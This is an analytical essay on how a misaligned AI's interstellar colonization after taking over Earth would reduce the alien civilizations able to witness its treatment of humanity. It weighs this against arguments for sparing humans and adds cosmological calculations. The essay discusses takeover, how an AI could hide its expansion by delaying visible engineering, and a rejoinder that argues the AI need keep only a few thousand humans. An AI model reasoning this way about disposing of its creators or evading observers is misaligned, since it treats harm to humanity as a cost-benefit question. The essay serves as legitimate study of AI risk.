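# How an expanding AI's own colonization narrows the set of civilizations that could observe it

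## The claim that an expanding AI removes its own potential witnesses

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Much writing on AI risk concerns the possibility that such an AI takes control of Earth and then has no further use for people. Some writers have looked for reasons it might let them live anyway. One is that alien civilizations may exist, and if the AI ever has to deal with them, they may judge it by how it treated the species that built it. Even an AI that cared nothing for humans could then keep them alive to protect its reputation.

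An AI that can take over a planet can probably also send probes to other stars and galaxies. No new civilization will evolve where its probes settle, so the AI's expansion reduces the number of civilizations that could observe it. The remaining potential observers are civilizations it meets at the edge of its territory and those that are older and farther away.

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a galaxy 100 million light-years from Earth has a planet whose most complex inhabitant today is something like a sponge. Left alone, the planet would have a species with telescopes 300 million years from now. If the AI takes control of Earth tomorrow and sends out probes at nine-tenths of the speed of light, light from the takeover reaches the planet after 100 million years, when its most complex life is still sponge-like. The probes arrive about 11 million years later and start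 turning planets and stars into whatever the AI can use, so the species with telescopes never evolves. That species would have come 200 million years too late to see the takeover itself, but it could have studied what Earth had become since, or travelled there and asked what happened to the people.

Here, a witness is any civilization that could learn, by any route, how the AI treated humanity. Preemption means keeping a civilization from emerging by occupying the place where it would have arisen. It differs from conquest because a conquered civilization existed and may have learned about that treatment before it was conquered.

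### The older argument: sparing humanity to look trustworthy

Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2017) addresses an AI that is still improving itself and has not yet become all-powerful, and gives it around 40 arguments for leaving humanity alive. Most resemble Pascal's wager in that they describe a situation that may be improbable but in which the AI would lose a great deal by killing humanity. Aliens are among the parties to what Turchin calls a universal deal. He argues that humans, the AI, the owners of any simulation it might be running in, and any other future intelligence would all do better if each generation of minds preserved the life and values of the generation that created it. The deal is "acausal", meaning that the parties never have to communicate because each works out what the others would do.

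Turchin's 2021 version of *Message to Any Future AI* makes the argument about aliens more precise. It starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Hail Mary" proposal, in which designers would give an AI the goal of following the lead of other AIs that might exist elsewhere in the multiverse. Turchin thinks the AI doesn't need this goal, because the possibility that an alien AI is observing it is enough. He appeals to Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which a man stranded in the desert gets a lift only if the driver, who reads faces well, can tell that he will pay once they reach town. Similarly, an AI that others may inspect does better if it really is the kind of agent that honours obligations it could escape.

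Turchin estimates that an AI commanding a galaxy could give humanity the energy of 100,000 stars by using one millionth of its resources, and he holds that this would raise the AI's chance of survival by more than a millionth. Much of that gain comes from the possibility that the AI is inside a simulation built to test it, which he puts above one half for an AI that accepts Bostrom's reasoning about simulations. Preempting aliens with probes would not affect the people running a simulation, so it weakens at most the part of his argument about aliens.

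*Time to Think about ASI Constitutions* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) groups Turchin's message with similar letters by James Miller and the essay's own author. They all appeal to the AI's interest instead of humanity's, and cite alien observers as one reason. The essay also cautions that any statement about a superintelligence's "best interest" projects human hopes and fears onto it. *Epistle to the Successor* (2025) revises an earlier letter into a plea for Earth-based life in general.

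The letters that followed Turchin's are more specific about who the aliens might be. The aliens may already be watching Earth and keeping out of sight. They may descend from the same microbes as humans, if rock or dust carried early life to several planets, and may resent the killing of humans as their distant relatives. Surviving humans could serve as ambassadors, and aliens who had picked up old radio signals from Earth might be able to distinguish a surviving population from one that the AI had recreated for show.

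One published rejoinder takes the AI's side and argues that any aliens powerful enough to matter are probably machines, many of which will have escaped their own makers and could become the AI's allies. It adds that the AI should be ready to fight any alien AI still loyal to its biological creators. If a few live humans prove useful, the rejoinder says, the AI can keep several thousand in a space habitat instead of leaving eight billion on Earth. The last point seems right as far as it goes, because an argument from reputation gives the AI reason to do only the minimum its audience would accept.

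More recent defenders rely less on wagers and more on the AI's uncertainty about whether other civilizations exist, where they are and how they reason. Killing humanity is irreversible, and a civilization that found out might conclude that the AI would break any agreement once it could do so safely, and exclude it from coalitions and bargains over resources. Keeping humans alive takes few resources and guards against this risk. The argument holds even if no other civilization exists, as long as the AI cannot rule one out. The defenders call the result a conditional and temporary reprieve, and they concede that distant aliens may be unable to tell real human well-being from a staged version.

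To show that the AI should expect peers, the defenders use the "grabby aliens" model of the economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues. In that model humanity has appeared early in cosmic history, and other expanding civilizations will appear later, perhaps within hundreds of millions of years. But by then the AI may have preempted some of them by settling the places where they would have arisen. In 300 million years, a front moving at nine-tenths of the speed of light covers 270 million light-years, and the future peers can arise only beyond that front.

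*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, a post that had appeared by mid-November 2025, comes close to making this claim. It proposes that humanity, while it still controls the transmitters, broadcast a message warning aliens never to run code that arrives from Earth. The message would also include a rule that aliens should treat an AI more favourably if it treated its creators well, and that humans will do the same for any AI the aliens create. The post also predicts that a misaligned AI would spread through the universe as quickly as possible. It treats that spread as a danger to the aliens but does not consider how many of them would be left to apply the rule.

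In the discussion under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, critics object that interstellar messages need enormous energy and will almost certainly reach nobody. A defender compares the sender to someone who shouts out of an open window that an intruder is about to kill him. He doesn't know whether the police are outside, but he wants the intruder to wonder whether they are. The comparison fits the first days after a takeover reasonably well, because the AI has little information about its surroundings. It is less clear that it fits an AI that has been exploring for a hundred million years and has had time to check whether anyone is there.

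### The argument in steps

The full argument combines ideas from different writers. The fast expansion comes from *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, the idea that settled space is closed to newcomers comes from Hanson's model, and the link between an audience and mercy comes from Turchin and the letter-writers after him.

1. After the takeover, the AI expands in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light.
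2. Space that the AI occupies produces no new independent civilizations.
3. Witnesses therefore come only from the frontier, where the AI meets civilizations that grew up outside its territory, or from older, distant civilizations that arose before its probes could stop them.
4. The AI's reputational reason to spare humanity depends on how many such witnesses remain, what they can learn, whether they care, and what they can do to the AI or for it.
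5. So an AI that expects to expand has a weaker reason than one would infer by counting every civilization that would have arisen had it stayed at home.

Premise 1 rests on strategic argument and engineering estimates. More matter and energy make almost any goal easier to reach, so an AI with almost any goal has a reason to expand, and its speed depends on what probes can do. Nobody has observed such an expansion. An AI that stayed on Earth would preempt nobody outside the solar system, so the older argument would apply to it unchanged. An AI could also expand faster than any probe by transmitting a program that takes over any civilization careless enough to run it, an idea that *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* takes from Turchin. The signal would travel at the speed of light, so its victims would have no time between the first news of the AI's takeover and the attack.

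Premise 2 is close to true by definition if "occupies" means that the AI uses the planets and starlight on which new life would depend. It has two gaps. First, the AI could set some planets aside and let evolution continue there, out of curiosity or for some purpose of its own, although a civilization that grew up in such a reserve would know only what the AI let it know. Second, the AI's own colonies could become independent witnesses. Orders take millions of years to cross between galaxies, and copies of the AI that run for that long out of contact may drift toward different goals. Some of the letters to future AI argue from this that an AI that spares its creators sets a precedent its own offspring might follow. The rejoinder proposes a continuous relay of ships that carry the original instructions from star to star, perhaps one every ten to a hundred years, and retake any system that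 has rebelled. That might keep colonies at neighbouring stars loyal to those instructions, but it looks much harder between galaxies, where even a prompt correction arrives millions of years late. If colonies do drift, the AI will have created potential witnesses in its own territory, and premise 2 fails even if no alien civilization arises there.

Premise 3 follows geometrically from the first two if we distinguish expanding civilizations from quiet ones. An expanding civilization, also called "grabby", "loud" or "aggressively expanding" in the literature, settles everything within reach until something stops it. A quiet civilization does not expand on a scale visible from afar. Two expanding civilizations will eventually share a border if each starts before the other's probes arrive and they are close enough for their fronts to meet. Each then becomes a frontier witness to the other. If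 a quiet civilization already exists when the AI's probes reach it, preemption has failed to remove it, but it may be unable to act on what it knows. If it lies beyond the farthest point the probes will ever reach, it can watch for as long as light from the AI's territory keeps arriving.

The same division applies to the aliens in the letters. Any hidden watchers near Earth were there before the takeover, and expansion can't undo what they have seen. The same is true of microbial cousins that already have a technological civilization. Cousins that are still microbes are in the same position as the sponges.

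There are several kinds of evidence for premise 4. Population models, which simulate where and when civilizations arise, can be used to estimate how many witnesses remain, and astronomical searches could find some that already exist. The models depend partly on how one reasons from the fact of one's own existence. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), for example, one favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in one's own situation they contain, which tends to favour a more crowded universe. What a distant civilization could learn depends on telescopes, relics and how long records last. There are only strategic arguments about whether it would care and what it could do. No experiment bears directly on any of these questions.

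The argument shows only that expansion weakens the AI's reason to spare humanity, and the weaker reason may still be enough. If sparing humanity takes a millionth of the AI's resources, as Turchin supposes, a handful of remaining witnesses might justify it. Expansion also removes a particular kind of witness: latecomers that would have arisen within the AI's reach after it had a long head start. The AI may have had little to fear from most of them. Meanwhile, expansion brings it into contact with other expanding civilizations, which it might otherwise have met only when they arrived. So although expansion reduces the number of witnesses, it may raise their average power.

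### Distance and time in an expanding universe

Treating space as fixed causes little error over 100 million light-years. Over billions of light-years, the distances between galaxies grow significantly while the probes and light travel, so cosmologists change the units to account for this expansion.

Comoving distance is distance with the expansion of the universe factored out. The scale factor a(t) is the size of the universe at time t relative to its size today. If two galaxies drift apart only because space expands, the distance between them at time t is a(t) times a constant, and that constant is their comoving distance. Galaxies keep nearly fixed positions on a comoving map.

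Conformal time is a rescaled time in which light covers equal comoving distances in equal intervals. Starting the clock at the takeover, one obtains it by adding up small intervals of ordinary time, each divided by the scale factor at that moment:

η(t) = ∫ dt′ / a(t′), from the takeover to t.

In these units, light that left Earth at the takeover has reached everything within a comoving radius of cη, where c is the speed of light. This region is called the light sphere. The colonization front is the outer edge of the volume that the AI's probes have reached. If the front moves at a constant fraction v of the speed of light relative to the galaxies it is passing, its comoving radius is vcη. A single coasting probe could not maintain this speed, because the expansion of space gradually slows it relative to the galaxies around it. Probes that stop, build new probes and launch them at full speed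 can maintain it, apart from the time lost at each stop.

A commenter under *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* describes this arrangement as a slower sphere growing inside a wider sphere of information. The discussion there also uses the Andromeda galaxy as an example, which is near enough that cosmic expansion doesn't matter. Andromeda is 2.5 million light-years away, so a ship traveling at nine-tenths of the speed of light would arrive about 280,000 years after a warning sent when it left. A civilization there that already had telescopes would have that long to look at Earth and prepare.

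The interval grows with distance, and beyond a certain point the probes never arrive. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the remaining conformal time is finite. Light that leaves Earth at the takeover will therefore never get beyond a certain comoving distance, and the front will get no farther than v times that distance.

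## Who receives light from Earth before the colonization front arrives

The light sphere and the AI's territory are both balls centred on Earth, with comoving radii of cη and vcη. The volume of a ball grows with the cube of its radius, so the share of the light sphere that the AI has occupied is

(vcη)³ / (cη)³ = v³.

The remaining share, 1 − v³, has received light from the takeover but not yet the probes. Because η cancels, the shares are the same after a thousand years and after ten billion. The table gives the shares for five speeds.

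| Expansion speed v | Occupied share of the light sphere (v³) | Share still open (1 − v³) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.8 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| 0.99 | 97.0% | 3.0% |

If the colonization front expands at 90% of the speed of light, the region that light has reached but the front has not is a shell with a thickness one-tenth of the light sphere's radius. This shell holds more than a quarter of the sphere's volume, because outer layers of a ball have more volume than inner layers of the same thickness.

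The same ratio, v³, gives the share of latecomers that the AI preempts, if at any given time civilizations would arise at the same rate everywhere in space. In any short interval, the number that would arise in a region is then proportional to its volume, so on average a share v³ of those that would arise inside the light sphere would do so in places the AI already holds. This share is the same for every interval, so it also holds for the total, even if the rate changes over time.

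Cosmologists use this geometry in reverse, to ask which alien expanders humans should be able to see. An expander is visible from Earth only if its light has reached Earth and its probes have not. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, find that for a given rate of appearance, the expected number of visible expanding civilizations is proportional to 1 − v³. *Why We Can't See Grabby Aliens*, a blog post on Hanson's model, reaches the same conclusion with a diagram showing that as expansion speed approaches the speed of light, there are fewer starting points from which an expander could be visible but not yet have arrived. The same reasoning applies here, with the AI as the expander and other civilizations in humanity's position.

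The share of latecomers in its light sphere that an expanding AI would preempt depends on how fast it expands. Olson and Ord mention Breakthrough Starshot, a spacecraft project with a target speed of 0.2c. An AI that expanded no faster than that would preempt fewer than one in a hundred of these latecomers, so the argument that its expansion reduces the number of civilizations that could observe it would hardly matter. At 0.99c it would preempt almost all of them.

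### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the probes leave at the moment of takeover. If they leave after a delay δ, measured in conformal time, the open share becomes 1 − v³(1 − δ/η)³. With a delay of one million years and v = 0.9, the open share is 47% when the light sphere has a radius of 10 million light-years. By the time the radius is a billion light-years, the open share is 27.3%, almost the same as with no delay. A late launch therefore mainly helps civilizations in nearby galaxies.

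The AI also loses little by waiting. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that a civilization that waits a million years before setting out loses about 0.02% of the galaxies it could have reached, and one that waits a billion years loses about 20%. So an AI might do well to wait for faster probes. If waiting a million years raised their speed from 0.9c to 0.95c, the front would reach civilizations more than about 17 million light-years from Earth sooner than if the AI had left at once with slower probes. Those civilizations would then have less time between the arrival of Earth's light and the arrival of the front.

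Another assumption is that the front keeps a constant speed. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, Olson (2015) has the probes stop at each galaxy for one thousand to ten thousand years and then coast for millions of years to the next. On a hop of three million light-years, a stop of ten thousand years would lower an average speed of 0.9c by about 0.3%. Cosmic expansion would slow probes much more if they never stopped to regain speed. Ord notes that a craft slowed this way may lose up to half of its reach, and halving the reach leaves one-eighth of the volume.

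The v³ estimate also requires civilizations to be spread evenly through space. This is a reasonable approximation only over large distances, because galaxies gather in clusters with large voids between them. According to Ord, matter starts to look uniform at a scale of about 300 million light-years. A front moving at 0.9c takes roughly 330 million years to travel that far. Until then, the share of civilizations that the AI preempts depends on which galaxies are nearby, and v³ is only a rough guide.

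Finally, the v³ fraction assumes that the AI has no rivals. If another expanding civilization stopped the front in some direction, the AI would preempt a smaller fraction of the latecomers. That wouldn't necessarily leave more room for new civilizations, since the rival would preempt them on its own side of the border.

### The limit set by cosmic expansion

In the standard model of cosmology, the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and cosmic distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. Ord calculates that light leaving Earth today will never get beyond a comoving distance of 16.5 billion light-years. He calls the sphere of that radius, which contains about 20 billion galaxies, the affectable universe because nothing done on Earth today can affect anything outside it. Cosmologists usually call its boundary the event horizon and define it as the limit beyond which events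 happening now will never be visible from Earth. Ord and Davis (2025), in *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, both place this boundary at a redshift of about 1.8, which means that light now arriving from galaxies at that distance has been stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength.

A front that keeps a constant speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light, eventually reaches a distance of v times 16.5 billion light-years. That is 8.3 billion light-years at v = 0.5, 14.9 billion at 0.9 and 16.3 billion at 0.99. At v = 0.9, the AI would eventually reach about 14.6 billion of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. The other 5.4 billion would receive light from Earth but never any probes.

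The AI would cover most of this volume fairly early in the life of the universe. Ord calculates that a civilization moving at any constant fraction of the speed of light reaches half of its attainable galaxies within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. Stars will still be burning and forming then, so without the AI, new civilizations might have kept appearing in those galaxies for much longer.

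The figure of 16.5 billion light-years assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, has a constant density, which is now in some doubt. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times. *Cosmographic Footprints of Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025) interprets DESI's results as a direct challenge to constant dark energy. *Effective Phantom Dark Energy* (2026) more cautiously notes that DESI's distance measurements do not directly show how dark energy behaves, and that the strongest constraints come from combining them with data from supernovae and the cosmic microwave background.

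Davis notes that an event horizon exists only in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating. If dark energy weakened enough for the acceleration to end, there would be no horizon, and the front would eventually reach every galaxy. If dark energy grew stronger, the horizon could be closer than Ord calculates. The v³ result holds in either case, because it depends only on the ratio of the front's radius to the light sphere's.

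### Four classes of civilization

Where and when a civilization arises determines what it can receive from Earth. Suppose that it arises at comoving distance r and at conformal time b after the takeover. Light from the takeover arrives at time r/c, and the front arrives at r/(vc) if it arrives at all. This gives four classes, of which the first three lie within the front's maximum reach:

- **Born before Earth's light arrives** (b is less than r/c). The civilization exists when light from the takeover passes, so it could in principle see the takeover happen. Any civilization that already exists today belongs here if the front will one day reach it.
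- **Born between the light and the front** (b is between r/c and r/(vc)). Light from the takeover has already passed. The civilization can see what Earth became afterwards, but it has missed the event itself.
- **Preempted** (b would have been later than r/(vc)). The AI's probes have already settled the place, so the civilization never arises.
- **Forever beyond the front** (r is greater than v times 16.5 billion light-years). The AI can neither preempt nor overrun the civilization. Light from Earth may still reach it.

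On the planet of sponges from the earlier example, a species with telescopes that evolves within the next 100 million years will exist before Earth's light arrives. A species that evolves in the following 11 million years will see only the aftermath, and the AI's arrival will prevent any later ones from evolving.

Expansion below the speed of light never preempts a civilization that would have seen the takeover directly, because such a civilization must already exist when the light passes, and the front always arrives later. The entire v³ loss consists of civilizations that would have arisen after the light passed. They could have learned about humanity's fate only from its aftermath, such as records, relics or the later state of the solar system. How much the AI gains by preempting them therefore depends on how much they would have learned from such evidence.

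The loss is a share of the latecomers, the civilizations that would arise after Earth's light reaches them. It can be a much smaller share of all civilizations. Suppose, for illustration, that civilizations would arise at a constant rate throughout the affectable universe, and that v = 0.9. Of those due in the next 10 billion years, about 97% would arise before Earth's light reached them, and the AI would preempt only about 2%. Of those due in the next 100 billion years, it would preempt about half. These percentages are calculated from the standard cosmological model and are not forecasts. The loss depends as much on when civilizations arise, which population models are used to estimate, as on the speed of the probes.

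Civilizations beyond the front are safe from the AI but limited in what they can see and do. Ord notes that in an accelerating universe, an observer sees only the first part of a distant galaxy's history, however long it waits. By the same calculation, a civilization 15 billion light-years from Earth would see roughly the first 1.6 billion years after the takeover. Toward the end of that period, events would seem to slow down and their light would become dimmer and redder.

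A civilization's ability to respond runs out at a similar distance. Ord calculates that a traveler at the speed of light could go at most about 8.3 billion light-years, half the radius of the affectable universe, and still return. A civilization farther away can see the takeover, but its response can never reach Earth. The response might still reach the AI's outer colonies, which are closer. At v = 0.9, a signal sent as soon as the takeover became visible would meet the advancing front only if it came from within about 15.7 billion light-years of Earth. Light from Earth reaches about 2.9 billion galaxies beyond that distance, where witnesses could see the takeover but could never reward or punish any part of the AI for it.

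### How much warning a civilization gets

The AI cannot preempt a quiet civilization that already exists in the front's path, but it will overrun it, and that limits how long the civilization can go on watching from a position of independence. If the AI had stayed at home, the civilization might have studied Earth for billions of years. Once the AI expands, it has only the interval between the light and the front:

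warning time = distance × (1/v − 1),

with distance in light-years and time in years. For Andromeda, this gives the 280,000 years mentioned earlier at v = 0.9, 2.5 million years at 0.5 and about 25,000 at 0.99.

In the discussion under *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, one commenter objects that 280,000 years is only about enough for one round trip across Andromeda at the speed of light. The reply is that a broadcast would reach many places in the galaxy at about the same time, so each could prepare without waiting for instructions. The same is true of light from the takeover, so civilizations in different parts of Andromeda could each see it for themselves, even if they had no time to agree on a common response.

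Over longer distances, the formula gives the warning in conformal time, and the number of ordinary years is larger because the universe has expanded by then. At v = 0.9, a civilization a billion light-years away gets about 120 million years instead of 111 million. At 10 billion light-years, it gets about 3.3 billion years, three times as many as the simple formula gives.

An observer in Andromeda would see the front leave Earth and cover 2.5 million light-years in 280,000 years, so it would seem to move at nine times the speed of light. The probes actually travel slower than light, but they follow closely behind the light they emit, so images of their whole journey arrive within a short period. This leaves the observer little time to watch any one stage of the expansion.

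### The probes and the visible front

These arrival times are the earliest that a civilization could notice something, and it may notice later. To learn anything from light that left Earth at the takeover, it needs telescopes that can pick out events on one planet. Large-scale engineering is easier to see but happens later.

*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) includes this delay in its model of expansion. The first probes form a thin wave of spacecraft, the probe front, that distant observers can't see. The saturation front passes any given place a time T later, when the expander has put most of the available matter there to use. Waste heat or the dismantling of stars would make this second front visible across great distances. One cause of expansion that Olson lists is an accidental AI catastrophe, in which a self-improving AI has a crude goal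 that gives it no reason to stop at the edge of its home planet, solar system or galaxy.

A civilization would see signs of engineering before the probes arrive only if it is far enough away for light to make up for the delay, T. Setting the two arrival times equal gives a minimum distance of c × vT/(1 − v). Olson's default T is 100 million years. With v = 0.9, the minimum is about 900 million light-years, and with v = 0.99 it is 9.9 billion. The shares in the table therefore overstate how much of the light sphere gets a visible warning.

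The result depends heavily on T, and nobody knows how long saturation would take. In his paper on visible size, Olson argues that if T is no longer than self-replicating probes would typically need to colonize a galaxy, it is short enough to treat as zero. If T were one million years, the minimum distance at v = 0.9 would be only 9 million light-years. An AI that wanted to stay hidden could lengthen T, but it would have to leave most of its new resources unused in the meantime.

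In extreme cases the visible front moves faster than light. The saturation front at time t is at the place that the probes reached at time t − T, and the expansion of the universe has carried that place outward since then. Olson's formula for its speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, is

v_s = v × a(t) / a(t − T),

where a is the scale factor. This breaks no law of physics, because nothing travels along the saturation front. The probes passed long before, more slowly than light, and the machines they left behind do the work on the spot. If v_s stays above 1, no civilization gets a visible warning from the engineering, and the first sign is the transformation of its own neighbourhood.

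Hiding an expansion this way requires very fast probes and a long delay. When the universe was 7.5 billion years old, around the earliest time at which Olson's model allows civilizations, it required probes at about 0.95c and a delay of 500 million years. It becomes harder as the universe ages. For an AI that takes over Earth today and expands at 0.99c, the formula requires a delay of roughly 150 million years at first and 175 million later on. In one of Olson's simulated universes, with probes at 0.94c and a delay of 800 million years, expanding civilizations have already saturated 98.8% of space, but someone in the remaining 1.2% has only a 2.5% chance of being able to see any of it.

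### When two expanders meet

Suppose a rival expander starts at the same cosmic time as the AI, expands at the same fraction v of the speed of light, and has its home at a comoving distance L from Earth. The fronts would meet halfway, after a conformal time of L/(2vc). Neither front can travel farther than v times 16.5 billion light-years, so they can meet only if L is less than twice that distance. This limit on L is 16.5 billion light-years at v = 0.5 and 29.7 billion at v = 0.9. A rival that starts later must be closer for the fronts to meet.

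Earth's light always reaches the meeting point before the fronts do, arriving at conformal time L/(2c). The rival has no colonies there yet, but its front is moving toward Earth, so its leading colonies receive light from the takeover at time L/((1 + v)c), which is always before the fronts meet. If the two homes are 2 billion light-years apart and both fronts move at 0.9c, these colonies receive that light about 60 million years before contact. If engineering becomes visible only after Olson's 100 million years, they first see signs of it only about 6 million years before contact.

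An expanding AI can meet a rival expander whose home planet never receives light from the takeover. At v = 0.9, the two can meet even if their homes are 25 billion light-years apart, although light leaving Earth at the takeover will never travel more than 16.5 billion light-years. The rival's frontier colonies see the takeover but are too far out to send word home. The AI would then meet colonists who had lost contact with their home planet billions of years earlier.

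## What population models say about how many witnesses remain

The number of rival expanders an AI would meet depends on how often they arise. Nobody has observed one, so researchers estimate the number with population models, which place civilizations in space and time at an assumed rate and calculate which of them meet.

### Expanding civilizations as growing bubbles

Olson takes his model from the physics of phase transitions. When water boils, bubbles of steam appear at random places and grow until they run into each other. Expanding civilizations behave the same way in his model, with settled space in place of steam. Olson and Ord write the share of space that is still unoccupied at time t as

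g(t) = exp(−α v³ s(t)).

- **α** is the rate at which expanding civilizations appear, at the period of cosmic history when they appear most often. Its unit is appearances per billion years in a comoving cube one billion light-years on a side.
- **v** is the expansion speed, which all expanders share.
- **s(t)** measures how much opportunity there has been for expansion. It equals ∫ F(t′) V(t′, t) dt′, summed over all times t′ before t. F(t′) is the appearance rate at time t′ relative to its peak, and V(t′, t) is the comoving volume that light emitted at t′ has covered by time t. F follows the formation of Earth-like planets, with a lag of several billion years for evolution. For today, Olson and Ord calculate s ≈ 1,268 in these units.

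The exponential is the chance that no expander has reached a randomly chosen place. An expander that started at t′ could have reached that place by now from anywhere within a volume v³V, so αv³s(t) is the average number of expanders that would have reached it. If expanders appear independently of one another, the chance that none has arrived is e raised to minus that average. The average includes some expanders that would have started inside another's territory and so never existed, but this doesn't change the result, because any place they would have reached is occupied anyway.

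The table applies the formula to the present day.

| Appearance rate α | Unoccupied at v = 0.2 | Unoccupied at v = 0.5 | Unoccupied at v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| 0.001 | 99.0% | 85.3% | 39.7% |
| 0.01 | 90.4% | 20.5% | 0.01% |

The number of remaining witnesses depends almost entirely on α, which theory hardly constrains. Before looking at any evidence, Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰ as equally plausible for the rate at which civilizations like ours appear. Our existence in unoccupied space is evidence against the highest rates, unless expansion is slow.

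### Hanson's three-parameter model

In *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to estimate the rate by treating humanity as a sample. In their model, the chance that an expander appears in any small region grows as (t/k)ⁿ, where t is the time since the Big Bang, k sets the timescale and n is a power. Each expander then spreads at the same speed, the model's third parameter, until it meets another.

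The power n is the number of very unlikely "hard steps" that the model assumes life must pass before it can expand. The chance of completing all of them by a given date rises as the n-th power of the time available. From the timing of events in Earth's history, Hanson and colleagues take six as their middle estimate of n and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. They set k by assuming that humanity might soon become an expander, which makes today's date a typical starting date. They estimate the speed from the absence of alien territories in our sky. Slow expanders would be conspicuous, so they conclude that expanders travel at more than half the speed of light.

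In this first version of the paper, expanders control between a third and a half of the universe at typical starting dates. Centauri Dreams' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2022) reviews the revised version, in which Hanson and his co-authors estimate that expanders now control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between 10⁵ and 3×10⁷ galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

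Hanson and colleagues use a density of about two million galaxies per cubic billion light-years. At that density, these territories would have radii of about 230 million to 1.5 billion light-years. An AI expanding at 0.9c with no rivals could reach 14.9 billion light-years. If the revised estimates are right, rivals would stop the AI long before cosmic expansion did.

The estimates depend heavily on treating humanity as a typical future expander. If humanity has no real chance of expanding, today's date is much weaker evidence of when expanders start. The number of hard steps is also in dispute.

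### How many neighbours an expanding AI would have

Suppose that expanders fill all of space and, to begin with, that they all start at the same moment. Each ends up with every place that is closer to its home than to anyone else's. If the homes are scattered at random, the resulting pattern is a Poisson–Voronoi tessellation. J. L. Meijering, who studied how crystals grow together, showed in 1953 that the average cell in three dimensions has 2 + 48π²/35 neighbours, or about 15.5.

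This number doesn't depend on how common expanders are or how fast they expand. If they are rarer, the cells are larger, but the pattern is the same. Hanson and colleagues point out that halving the expansion speed in their model halves the average distance between civilizations and otherwise leaves the pattern unchanged.

Staggered starting times lower the average. In the simulations by Hanson and colleagues, later civilizations tend to get small territories in the crevices between older ones, where there is room for only a few neighbours. For a birth rate that is constant in conformal time, Meijering's average falls to about 13.3. His method also works for a chance of birth that grows as the p-th power of conformal time, and then gives

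average neighbours ≈ 2 + (48π²/35) × (2p + 3)/(3p + 3).

With p = 0, all civilizations start at the same time and the average is again 15.5 neighbours. Hanson and colleagues usually convert from ordinary to conformal time by tripling the power, so six hard steps give p = 18 and an average of 11.3 neighbours. Their range of 3 to 12 steps gives averages of 11.1 to 11.5. The estimate should be no more precise than "about eleven", because the formula counts separate stretches of border and two civilizations can share more than one.

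An AI that started earlier than most of its rivals would have a larger territory and more neighbours than average, while a latecomer would have less territory and fewer neighbours. Galaxy clustering also matters for the smallest territories in the revised estimates, because those territories are not much larger than the clusters and voids.

In a crowded universe, an AI would therefore have around a dozen witnesses on its frontier. Many more expanders could see Earth from farther away. If each expander holds between 10⁵ and 3×10⁷ of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's affectable universe, light from the takeover would eventually enter roughly 700 to 200,000 territories. Most of their owners would never share a border with the AI, although they might deal with civilizations that do.

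### If expanders are too rare to fill space

The number of neighbours falls towards zero if expanders are so rare that cosmic expansion separates them before they meet. Two expanders that start today and spread at 0.9c can meet only if their homes are within 29.7 billion light-years of each other. A sphere of that radius has about a quarter of the volume of the observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us. There would therefore have to be about four rivals per observable universe for an AI to expect even one frontier witness. At 0.5c, there would have to be about 22.

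With one rival per observable universe and v = 0.9, the AI would have about a 23% chance of ever meeting anyone. With one per hundred observable universes, the chance would be about 0.3%.

If there were four rivals per observable universe, expanders travelling at 0.9c would eventually occupy only about 12% of space. The AI would still expect to meet one of them, because two fronts moving toward each other cover twice the distance that either covers alone.

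### How many witnesses the AI's own expansion removes

There would be far more witnesses if no civilization preempted another. In Hanson's model with six hard steps, the number of expanders that would have arisen in a region grows as the sixth power of the universe's age, so it would be 64 times today's number when the universe is twice its current age. If expanders now hold 40–50% of space, an average territory would then have produced roughly 40 to 50 expanders, where the model has only one. The exact number is uncertain because Hanson and colleagues defend the power law only for a limited period around the present.

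But the AI's own expansion causes only a small part of this loss. If the AI stayed at home in a crowded universe, its neighbours would settle most of the space it left free and preempt latecomers there, as the AI would have. Under Hanson's power law, removing a single expander would allow an average of at most p/(p + 3) extra expanders to arise, or 0.86 for six hard steps. The actual number would be lower because some of these extra expanders would preempt each other.

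In a nearly empty universe, the AI removes few rivals because few would have arisen. With four rivals per observable universe, even the largest territory an AI could settle at 0.9c would have produced only about 0.13 of them on average. So in both cases, an average AI's expansion prevents less than one expanding witness from arising.

Olson and Ord use q for the fraction of human-stage civilizations (those that reach roughly our level of development) that go on to expand. There are then 1/q human-stage civilizations for every one that expands, and almost all of them are quiet if q is small. By the same calculation, the AI's expansion in a crowded universe could prevent up to 0.86/q human-stage civilizations from arising. That is about 34 if one in 40 expands and 860,000 if one in a million does. The witnesses lost to preemption are therefore mainly quiet civilizations, which have the least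 power to reward or punish an AI.

Many other quiet civilizations would already exist when the AI's probes arrived. Manuel Scherf and Helmut Lammer of the Austrian Academy of Sciences estimate that the nearest technological civilization in the Milky Way may be about 33,000 light-years away (Schreiber, 2025, *Alien civilizations may be far rarer than hoped study suggests*). They think it would have to last at least 280,000 years to exist at the same time as ours. Probes moving at 0.9c would reach it only about 3,700 years after light from the takeover did.

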